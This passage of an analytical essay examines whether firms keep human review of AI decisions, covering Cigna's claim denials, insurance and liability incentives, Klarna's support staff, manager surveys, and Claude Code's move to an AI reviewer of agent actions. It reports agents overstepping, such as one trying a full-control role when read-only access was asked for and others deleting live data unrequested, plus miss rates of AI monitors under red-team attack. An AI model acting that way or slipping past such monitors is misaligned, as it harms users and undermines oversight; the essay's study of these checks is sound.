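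The Cigna documents show how little work such a signature can involve. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, while five-minute reviews would take 25,000 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, the signatures would cost the insurer $15,000 and the reviews $3.75 million. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. Another former official said that executives thought the programme's legality might be unclear, but that the company's lawyers approved it.

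Strict enforcement of the duty to review claims carefully might have led Cigna to pay more claims instead of reviewing them. In 2014, the company estimated that adding one nerve test to its matching system would let it refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Processing an ordinary denial could cost more than that, so refusing these claims after a normal review could have lost money. Before adding the test to the system, Cigna had paid for it. The duty can therefore protect patients even if no doctor reviews their claims.

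Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the case depends on whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California law requires, or only a person can. Cigna says that its system isn't AI and only speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests. It adds that the system reviews claims after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial.

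In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd found that three plaintiffs couldn't sue over the system because it hadn't processed their insurance claims. He also dismissed the legal claims for unpaid benefits, while allowing the patients to amend them. But he let allegations that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members go ahead. The plan promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This suggests that a signature may fail as a legal defence, although the judge was interpreting the plan's wording and hadn't yet heard the evidence at trial.

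The case against Cigna was still in its evidence-gathering stage in late August 2026, with two named plaintiffs left. According to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29 to file their argument for suing on behalf of a wider group of patients. Trial is scheduled for November 30, 2027, and a similar class action is under way in Connecticut. If Cigna loses, insurers across the country will have a stronger reason to make sure their doctors open the files.

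### Insurance and the promise to pay

Insurance normally weakens a firm's reason to prevent errors. If 2% of decisions cause a $1,000 loss and a review catches half of those errors, the review saves an uninsured firm an average of $10 per decision. If a policy leaves the firm paying only $200 of each loss, the review saves it $2, so a review costing $4 is no longer worthwhile. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging lower premiums to firms that check carefully, or by refusing to cover the losses.

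*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that exclusions for generative AI started appearing in general liability policies in January 2026. Other insurers offered dedicated AI cover worth tens of millions of dollars per organisation. A firm that loses cover bears the full $1,000 again, so careful review becomes worthwhile. Having an employee approve the decision may not restore the cover, because some exclusions, depending on their wording, could apply to any loss involving AI.

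Bauer focuses mainly on how insurance affects a firm's promises. When AI writes every report fluently, a client can't tell whether the firm still has people who would notice a mistake. A promise to pay when something goes wrong can reveal this, because the promise costs a firm less if it catches more errors.

Suppose the AI fails in 10% of jobs. A firm with capable people corrects 80% of the failures, and a firm without them corrects 20%. Clients can prove half of the failures that remain. A promise to pay $10,000 for each proven failure costs the capable firm an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100 per job, and it costs the other firm $400. If clients pay $200 more for a job with the promise, only the capable firm gains by offering it. The same is true of any promised payment between $5,000 and $20,000.

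Now suppose the AI's failure rate falls to 1%. Capable people prevent a tenth as many failures, so clients might pay only $20 extra. The same promise still tells the firms apart, since it costs the capable one $10 and the other $40. But the capable firm now earns $10 per job from the arrangement instead of $100, while its people may cost as much to employ as before. (The example ignores the value that clients place on the payout itself.)

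The promise also has to be credible. A firm with $1 million of capital can't credibly promise to pay $10 million, so it needs an insurer. In Bauer's model, the range of jobs for which a promise can show that a firm has capable people depends on the firm's own capital plus the share of the insurer's money backed by audits. If the insurer adds $10 million but never checks the firm's staff, the range is no wider than with the firm's $1 million alone, because careful and careless firms pay the same premium for the insured part. If audits reveal the truth half the time and premiums are actuarially fair, the effective amount rises to $6 million, which is the firm's $1 million plus half of the insurer's $10 million. An insurer that inspects training records and emergency drills could therefore give firms a reason to keep people who can catch errors.

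Contract law also limits the damages a contract can set. A client who can prove only half of all failures needs a promise of twice her loss for each proven failure to recover the full amount on average. According to Bauer (2026), *The Institutional Window*, American courts enforce no more than the actual loss, while English courts may allow more if the client has a legitimate interest in the clause. American firms would therefore have to make failures easier to prove, for example by keeping better logs. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer adds that a long enough loss of insurance could lead English courts to stop recognising such an interest, and that restoring the cover wouldn't necessarily reverse this. He knows of no court that has yet accepted maintaining human skill as a legitimate interest.

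The three papers are theoretical, and Bauer, who discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy, calibrates most of the figures instead of estimating them from firms' behaviour. The papers show how a promise could support human oversight, but they don't show that firms are making such promises. In *The Institutional Window*, if people learn only from AI failures, the share of cases they must work on to maintain their skill rises as failures get rarer. Bauer puts that share at 75% for software development, where the failure rate is 30%, and 92% for radiology, where it is 10%. People surely learn from ordinary cases too, so these shares are probably too high. If they are even roughly right, though, preserving the skill behind the promise would use up much of the labour that AI was supposed to save.

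### If AI becomes safer than people

Once AI makes fewer mistakes than people, negligence law could discourage human review. If reviewers correct one wrong decision in every 1,000 but wrongly overturn two, removing them would prevent harm and save money, so a firm might be negligent under the Learned Hand formula for keeping them. A doctor would also find it harder to justify overruling the AI. The mock-jury results already point in this direction, although the participants knew the AI had been right in the case before them.

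Strict product liability gives a maker no lasting reason to pay for a human reviewer either. If the maker owes damages for a defect whether or not somebody approved the output, a reviewer helps it only by preventing harm. The same is true of an insurer that prices policies by expected losses. If AI causes fewer claims alone than with a reviewer, the insurer should eventually offer lower premiums to firms that remove the reviewer, unless it worries that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

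As AI errors become rarer, using a human's signature to shift blame would stay profitable much longer than careful review because it costs so little. In the example at the start of this section, a signature saves $700 per error and costs three cents, so it pays until the AI errs less than once in about 23,000 cases. Careful review stops paying at one error in 125, even if the firm bears the whole loss. Between those two rates, a firm that could shift blame would keep the human's name on the decision without paying her to examine it. Courts can remove this incentive by giving no credit for an approval unless someone can show that the reviewer really checked the decision, and Judge Drozd's ruling suggests they might.

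Some laws require a person to make the decision, as when an insurer denies a claim, a scan is read or an airliner is flown. These laws apply whatever the AI's error rate, until legislators change them. If a law's only purpose is to prevent errors, the case for changing it will grow as AI improves. But Article 22 of the GDPR also lets people explain their circumstances and challenge a decision, and a bank's customers may want that even if its AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

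## Will customers and managers pay for a human?

A bank customer may want a person to reconsider her loan application, and a bank manager may refuse to let an AI approve loans alone. The customer might simply prefer dealing with people. The manager mostly wants to avoid losses, so he will probably stop paying for a reviewer once he believes the AI is reliable enough.

### What a customer pays for

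Suppose a support conversation costs a firm $6 more with a person than with an AI, and the AI fails to solve the problem 5 percentage points more often. If each failure costs the customer $40 in time and trouble, the person's greater reliability is worth $2 to her. If she would also pay $5 just to talk to a human, the firm can charge her $7 extra and make a profit. Once the AI becomes as reliable as the person, she would pay only the $5, and the firm would lose money on every human conversation. If the AI becomes 5 points more reliable than the person, she would pay only $3 extra.

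Some experiments suggest that customers do prefer people. In 2019, Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that people would pay less for medical care from a computer than from a human provider. The same year, Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment in which chatbots or employees made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial firm. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient employees, but announcing the chatbot at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. The effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so customers today may well react less strongly.

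In a newer experiment, reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people gave up money to keep decisions in their own hands. The 330 online participants earned money for correct answers on three tasks: judging skin images for cancer, approving loans and spotting fake hotel reviews. For each of 30 cases, they could answer themselves or hand the case to one of ten simulated AI systems. Thirty of the participants saw full information about every system, so they could always identify one that was right 90% of the time, but they handed over only 57.7% of cases.

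A correct answer earned 30 coins. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people would be right about 55% of the time, so each case a participant kept for herself cost her an expected 10.5 coins, about a third of the prize. That is a large loss, but she may not have known she was taking it. People who overestimate their own judgment would make the same choice as people who enjoy being in control. A participant's choice to keep a decision also doesn't show that she would pay a stranger in a call centre to make it.

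### What experience teaches

Familiarity with AI may not be enough to remove distrust of it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people learn from experience but often draw the wrong lesson, because they expect the same tasks to be hard for an AI as for a person. When an AI fails at something easy for people, they take it as a sign that the AI is generally bad.

In one test, 905 current or expecting parents saw real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. Some saw understandable mistakes and others saw strange ones, which other parents had rated as equally useless. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, explaining where to install one is an understandable mistake, while recommending baby food is a strange one. Of those who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39%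 of those who saw the strange ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so one strange answer could drive away customers it would have served well.

The same habit can also make people trust AI too much. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI on maths problems and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones. But when the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for both, compared with 15% when it appeared as a neutral "black box". The AI in these maths experiments was ChatGPT 3.5, whose scores are long out of date, but people may still generalise from an AI's successes in the same way.

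### Klarna's human option

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that automated customer service and then started hiring again. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction and cut repeat inquiries by 25%. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

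At 2.3 million conversations a month, $40 million a year is about $1.45 per conversation. A customer wouldn't have to prefer people very strongly for a human conversation to be worth that cost. But Klarna doesn't charge for support, so it can recover the cost only if better service keeps customers or brings in new ones.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. He said customers should always be able to reach a person if they wanted one, and Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible schedules. The company added this human option without giving its AI assistant less to do, although many commentators took the change as a retreat from AI. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, and had saved $60 million.

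All these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing for or had just completed a stock market listing and had reason to look efficient. The case also doesn't separate two reasons customers might pay more for a human. A better assistant would reduce the demand for people if customers wanted them because the assistant handled complicated problems badly, but it might not if customers wanted reassurance that somebody was there.

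### When customers can't see quality

Customers often can't tell a good AI from a bad one before using it. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. Buyers who can't tell the products apart will pay only what an average one is worth, which may be too little to keep the good sellers in business.

The payoffs in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues can illustrate this. A good system, right 90% of the time, is worth 27 coins per case to a user. A bad one, right 15% of the time, is worth 4.5. Suppose a good system costs 18 coins to supply. If 30% of systems are bad, an average one is worth 20.25 coins and good suppliers can cover their costs. If 60% are bad, the average falls to 13.5. Good suppliers then leave the market, and only systems worth 4.5 coins remain.

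Even an imperfect label can keep good suppliers in this market. In the experiment, some participants saw an accuracy score for each system. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in tests but would do badly in practice. When 60% of systems are bad, two thirds of the high-scoring ones are good. A high-scoring system is therefore worth 19.5 coins on average, which is enough for good suppliers to stay. The table shows how participants responded. Its second column combines participants who saw scores with those who didn't, because the scores made no clear difference to how many cases people handed over.

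| Bad systems in the pool | Cases handed to AI | Bad systems among those chosen, no scores | Bad systems among those chosen, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 32% | 6% |
| 60% | 48% | 57% | 35% |
| 90% | 33% | 92% | 85% |

The scores helped participants choose better systems in every case, though much less when nearly all the systems were bad. Participants used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. They got feedback after every case, but their estimates of how many systems were bad barely improved.

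Erlei and colleagues kept prices fixed, so they didn't test whether good suppliers would leave. They also didn't offer a human service that might have signaled quality. A human service, like a promise to pay damages, signals quality only if it costs a firm with a good AI less than a firm with a bad one. That is true of a person whom customers can reach when the AI fails, because a better AI fails less often, but not of a person who answers every call.

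Letting customers reach a person costs a firm less as its AI improves, so this option could outlast the regular checking of decisions. If each call to a person costs $10 and customers ask for one only when the AI fails, the option costs an average of $2 per conversation at a 20% failure rate and 20 cents at a 2% failure rate. If customers value the option at 50 cents per conversation, a firm gains by offering it only at the lower of those rates. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the option costs two cents per conversation, plus whatever the firm spends on keeping a few people trained and available.

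The signal weakens if many customers ask for a person right away, because both firms then pay for those calls. It fails if the firm hides the phone number, or if the person who answers can only repeat what the AI decided.

### The managers' surveys

Managers have more information than customers, but surveys of them in 2026 gave mixed results. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys in which the technology publication VentureBeat asked whether firms let AI agents change live software after automated tests, without human review. Among respondents whose firms used autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this for some changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

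The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at firms with such agents. Even in a random sample of that size, the 56% could be off by nine points either way. VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose to take part, so the samples weren't random, and the July and August groups were separate. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI, 53% compared with 44% in July. But the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so the change in who responded doesn't account for the drop.

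Other answers give more reason for doubt. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Firms rarely adopt software that fast, so the July and August respondents probably differed in ways VentureBeat didn't measure. Spending plans hardly changed, with 31% in July and 30% in August naming human review as the reliability investment that would grow most. If managers had suddenly lost confidence in automated tests, more of them would probably have planned to spend more on reviewers.

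They would have had reason to lose confidence. Of the August respondents whose firms tested AI before release, 61% said at least one system had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year.

The consulting firm KPMG's figures changed even more. Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, cites a KPMG survey released in October in which 67% of technology-sector leaders reported that their firms had identified high-risk uses where AI may not decide alone, up from 22% a quarter earlier. The earlier quarter's report, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q2 2026* (2026), covers 100 leaders at American firms with revenue of at least $1 billion, but doesn't include the 22% figure.

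If both quarters had samples of 100, chance would explain a difference of only about 12 points. But KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026) put the figure at 64% in the quarter before the 22%. A change in the respondents, the wording or the list of answers is more likely than most of the large technology firms with such bans dropping them in the second quarter and about as many firms bringing them back in the third. If so, the 67% is a return to the earlier level, not a sign that firms have become much more cautious. Technology firms also aren't typical, since KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026) put the share across all industries at 43%.

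KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025) had recorded an earlier jump. The share of firms requiring human oversight because they weren't yet comfortable with autonomous agents rose from 45% to 61% in a quarter. The share barring agents from sensitive data without human oversight rose from 45% to 63%, and the share planning to buy agents from trusted suppliers rose from 55% to 74%. These answers are very different, yet all rose by 16 to 19 points, so respondents may just have been ticking more boxes. The increases may also be real, because many more firms had agents to make rules about. Fortune (2025) reports that among the 130 leaders in that survey, the share whose firms had deployed agents had reached 42%, up from 11% six months earlier.

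In a survey of senior AI executives published in September, however, the accounting firm EY (2026) found that firms are deploying autonomous AI faster than they build controls for it. The surveys don't necessarily conflict, since a manager can forbid an AI to approve loans alone and still have no good way to notice when it does.

### Letting go in steps

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields from banking to defence. Several said they build trust in stages. A consultant on underwater robots said his customers wanted an operator to press one button to wake the vehicle and another to send it on its mission. He split that goal into some 250 parts to engineer one by one, and expected trust to follow as each step proved robust.

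He also described engineers who gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. The vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its automatic kill switch stopped it.

Some of the people interviewed planned to keep human oversight. A retail bank had a policy of keeping people in the loop, which the researchers describe as a commitment by the bank, not a property of the model. Another practitioner said he didn't trust AI at all and relied on human validation and other outside checks. The researchers chose interviewees for their varied experience, mostly through professional contacts and recommendations, so the interviews can't show how common each view is.

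Managers who do plan to end human review see it as a temporary step until they have enough evidence to drop it. KPMG's first-quarter survey fits this view, with 57% of leaders across industries expecting people mainly to manage and direct AI agents over the next two to three years. That forecast covers only a short period, and people could direct agents while approving very few of their decisions.

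How quickly a firm can gather evidence of an AI's reliability depends on the work. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines told Bosch and colleagues that AI was most valuable in handling disruptions, where results are visible in seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where they take weeks. An engineer working on driver assistance had a target of one failure per 100 million hours. To be 95% confident of meeting it from experience alone, his company would need about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars driving day and night would need about four months to log those hours, and any major change to the software could restart the count. A firm that processes a few thousand insurance claims a year could never gather comparable evidence about its rarest and most expensive mistakes.

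Managers' trust in AI is therefore mostly an estimate of its reliability, so it should change as AI improves, though not always smoothly or for the right tasks. In a model by Dreyfuss and Raux, people who expect AI to share human strengths and weaknesses adopt it later than they should. Once they adopt it, they also use it for tasks that people still do better. A manager who has kept reviewers for years because the AI made a few absurd mistakes could respond to a run of impressive results by removing the reviewers from routine and difficult cases at the same time.

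## What happened to human approval when AI agents took on software work?

Within about a year, software developers stopped individually approving most of their AI agents' actions. The change is clearest in Claude Code. At the start of 2026, it asked users before changing a file or running a command, unless they had turned the prompts off. By November, an AI reviewer decided by default whether to allow these actions.

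### From approving to interrupting

Users started letting go before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.)

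These users moved from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That explains some of the increase in interruptions. But some interruptions weren't oversight. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And people who stay for 750 sessions probably trusted the agent more to begin with, so the figures don't show how far experience changed anyone's habits.

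When other companies built agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex. If complex actions go wrong more often, they should get more human involvement under the break-even rule. Anthropic's explanation for the lower figure is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Users who saw approval prompts nearly always said yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and in August 2026 the company put it at 97%. Users also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, Anthropic reports, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approved some commands in advance. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission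 checks switched off. For many people, "manual approval" therefore no longer covered the commands that could do the most damage.

### An AI takes over the approvals

Anthropic introduced the AI reviewer, which it calls auto mode, on March 24, 2026, and opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions, while large companies could still choose. By November 12 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although automated scripts and a setup for American health data still started with manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps, extending the change beyond programming.

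Routine actions, such as reading a file, skip the AI reviewer. The rest get a quick check that leans towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower second check. This is selective review again, with AI both choosing what needs closer review and reviewing it. The reviewer sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't sway it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program falls back on asking the user for approval.

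In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. An AI reviewer stopped it.

In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that switching would arguably be a step backwards for a user who checked every action carefully. In August, it based its case on a comparison with ordinary users, chiefly the experiment in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

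### Faster work, and perhaps safer

Anthropic reports that, among team and enterprise customers, users of the AI reviewer ship about 25% more pull requests, the proposed changes that developers submit for others to accept. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and developers with long tasks to run had the most reason to switch. But a gain of that size is plausible, because prompts slow work mainly by making the agent wait. If an agent needs approval after every ten minutes of work and its user takes two and a half minutes to notice, the agent works only 80% of the time. Removing the prompts would then raise its output by 25%.

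The safety comparison uses sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, turned up in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer.

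These percentages are shares of the sessions that monitoring flagged, and Anthropic doesn't report how many it flagged. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 sessions with the AI reviewer, perhaps because those ran longer. Then 63 sessions with manual approval would be harmful, compared with 72 with the AI reviewer. Users also chose their own mode, and the data came only from accounts that let Anthropic use it for analysis and training. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in agents that run longer. The result makes it less likely that the switch caused a large increase in harm, but it doesn't show that harm fell by more than half.

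Apollo Research, an outside safety company, did some of the testing by attacking the AI reviewer with synthetic cases. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday use.

### What people still decide

People kept more control over what the agent did than over how it did it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that users made about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of execution decisions across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. They also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which fits this division.

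Reviewing a plan also takes little time for the amount of work it covers. A typical session has about four turns of roughly ten actions each, so a user who spends two minutes on a plan for the whole session spends about three seconds per action. The agent can still make mistakes in carrying out a good plan, and the AI reviewer and the later check of the finished code have to catch them.

At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, which have adopted the AI reviewer, agents work without step-by-step approval but still hand the completed pull requests to engineers. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes most sense if such changes are rare enough for people to look at each one afresh.

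### Who reads the finished code?

The best independent evidence comes from one software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests.

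| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but a smaller share of the total. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and the number of approvals without comments doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and they approved much of the additional code without looking at it closely.

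Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI. Either way, AI-written code seems to take more of a reviewer's time than you would expect from its size.

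In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Many of these projects rarely review anything, so that figure doesn't by itself show that oversight collapsed. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on people's work.

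The share of agents' pull requests that humans review may still be falling. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, 44.3% of agents' merged pull requests in the more established projects had no human reviewer in May and June 2026, and 54.5% had none in July and August. The samples contain only 230 and 268 pull requests, so a few busy projects could account for much of the rise.

Reviewers report more pressure and less thorough reviews. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked, 47% said that since AI began writing code, they more often gave a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to go easier on authors with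 a good record, but now feels he must treat every pull request as an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the author has read. Reviewers can therefore no longer rely on an author's record to decide which code to check closely.

Most of the developers surveyed (71%) said their reviews had shifted from small errors towards design and purpose. AI tools make this possible by handling the small errors, but the volume of code also forces it. Developers who used AI to help them review found it no easier to keep up, perhaps because those with the most to review were the most likely to use it. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, so the survey may overrepresent people with complaints.

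### Does less human review mean more defects?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, and AI-written code didn't receive unusually many follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out problems that take a year to surface. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 agent-written bug fixes that projects had accepted, and found that acceptance didn't reliably indicate quality. Neither study isolates what happens when nobody reviews the code.

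The human review that firms are giving up was never very thorough. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in code that was later approved. Reviewers are also inconsistent. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, asked four project maintainers to judge 296 AI-written changes, mixed with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of those 47. However, they noticed problems that automated tests didn't, and would have rejected many AI-written changes that passed the tests.

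### What an AI reviewer costs and misses

A half-hour review of a pull request costs $50 if the developer earns $100 an hour. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured what an AI review costs. Three Claude models, from the small Haiku to the large Opus, each reviewed the same 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a later recheck showed that 55 were wrong. A setting called "effort" controls how much work a model does before it answers.

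| AI reviewer | Cost per review | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, low effort | $0.002 | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku, high effort | $0.008 | 51% | 11% |
| Sonnet, high effort | $0.047 | 49% | 9% |
| Opus, high effort | $0.120 | 45% | 6% |

Even the most expensive setting costs about 1/400 as much as the developer, and reviews typically took less than a minute. But every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because in 32 of the 55 cases, the stricter test may require something nobody had asked for. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes a tool for this kind of review, though the results are unfavorable to the product.

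An AI reviewer this weak can still displace a human reviewer. Suppose one change in ten contains a defect that would cost the firm $2,000, and a developer whose review costs $50 catches half of them. Her review saves $100 on average, so it is worth paying for. If the firm runs Opus first, which catches 55% of the defects for 12 cents a review, only 4.5% of changes still contain one. She still catches half of the defects that reach her, but her review now saves only $45 on average, so the firm saves money by dropping it.

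The calculation assumes that she catches half of whatever the AI misses. In general, a human review after an AI review pays when

*p* × (1 − *a*) × *h* × *L* > *c*,

where *a* is the AI reviewer's catch rate and *h* is the share of its misses that the person catches. If she is good at spotting what the AI overlooks, *h* might be 80%, and her review is worth $72. If she finds mostly the same defects as the AI, it could be close to zero. (Anthropic's testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that its AI reviewer missed, which makes *h* about 5%.) Developers who now concentrate on design and purpose may be raising *h*, since those are the questions on which AI reviewers are likely to lack information.

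An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but a second review by the same model seems to add little. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its reviews, none of the verdicts changed.

### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may also miss an error for the same reason that the AI author made it, though models can catch many of their own errors. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws and recognised 79% as vulnerable. They evidently had knowledge that they hadn't used when writing the code.

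AI review becomes unreliable when errors can't be spotted from the code alone. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a Claude model reviewing code written by Claude found all five common bugs in every run. For bugs that required knowledge of the business to detect, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function calculated rates with the wrong method, and in all five runs the reviewer raised a different objection and declared the method correct. Detection varied just as widely when models from other companies reviewed the code.

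Shared memories can also mislead a reviewer. Opus had apparently seen many of the official Django fixes in training. It accepted 71% of wrong changes when its review drew on a memory of such a fix, and 46% when it didn't. However, the changes in the first group may have been harder to judge.

A firm might hope to solve the problem by adding AI reviewers, since each one costs so little. How much they add depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If *n* reviewers are equally good and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the group carries about as much information as

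*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure, as its title indicates.

Buying models from different companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at about 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those models are now old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors, both across vendors and between two different kinds of AI judge.

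If two reviewers each miss 45% of defects and their errors are unrelated, 20% of defects get past both. That share rises to 25% if the correlation between their errors is 0.21, and to 39% if it is 0.77, in which case the second reviewer catches only 6 more defects in every 100.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on exam-style questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

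A firm could instead reject any change that even one AI reviewer objects to. But if 15 reviewers each wrongly rejected 6% of good changes, independently of one another, together they would block about 60% of good changes. A more modest option is to use different models to write and review code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes planting known defects to test whether this reduces shared blind spots, since public records rarely show which model wrote the code and which reviewed it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the benefit seemed to depend on how thoroughly the writing model had already checked its own work, and some reviewers broke correct code.

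A firm could use the same planted defects to measure what its human reviewers add, by counting how many they catch that the AI reviewers missed. A developer who opens only the pull requests on which AI reviewers disagree will never find the defects that all of them miss, so she also has to review some of the code they all approved.

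## Why do radiologists still read scans that AI can read?

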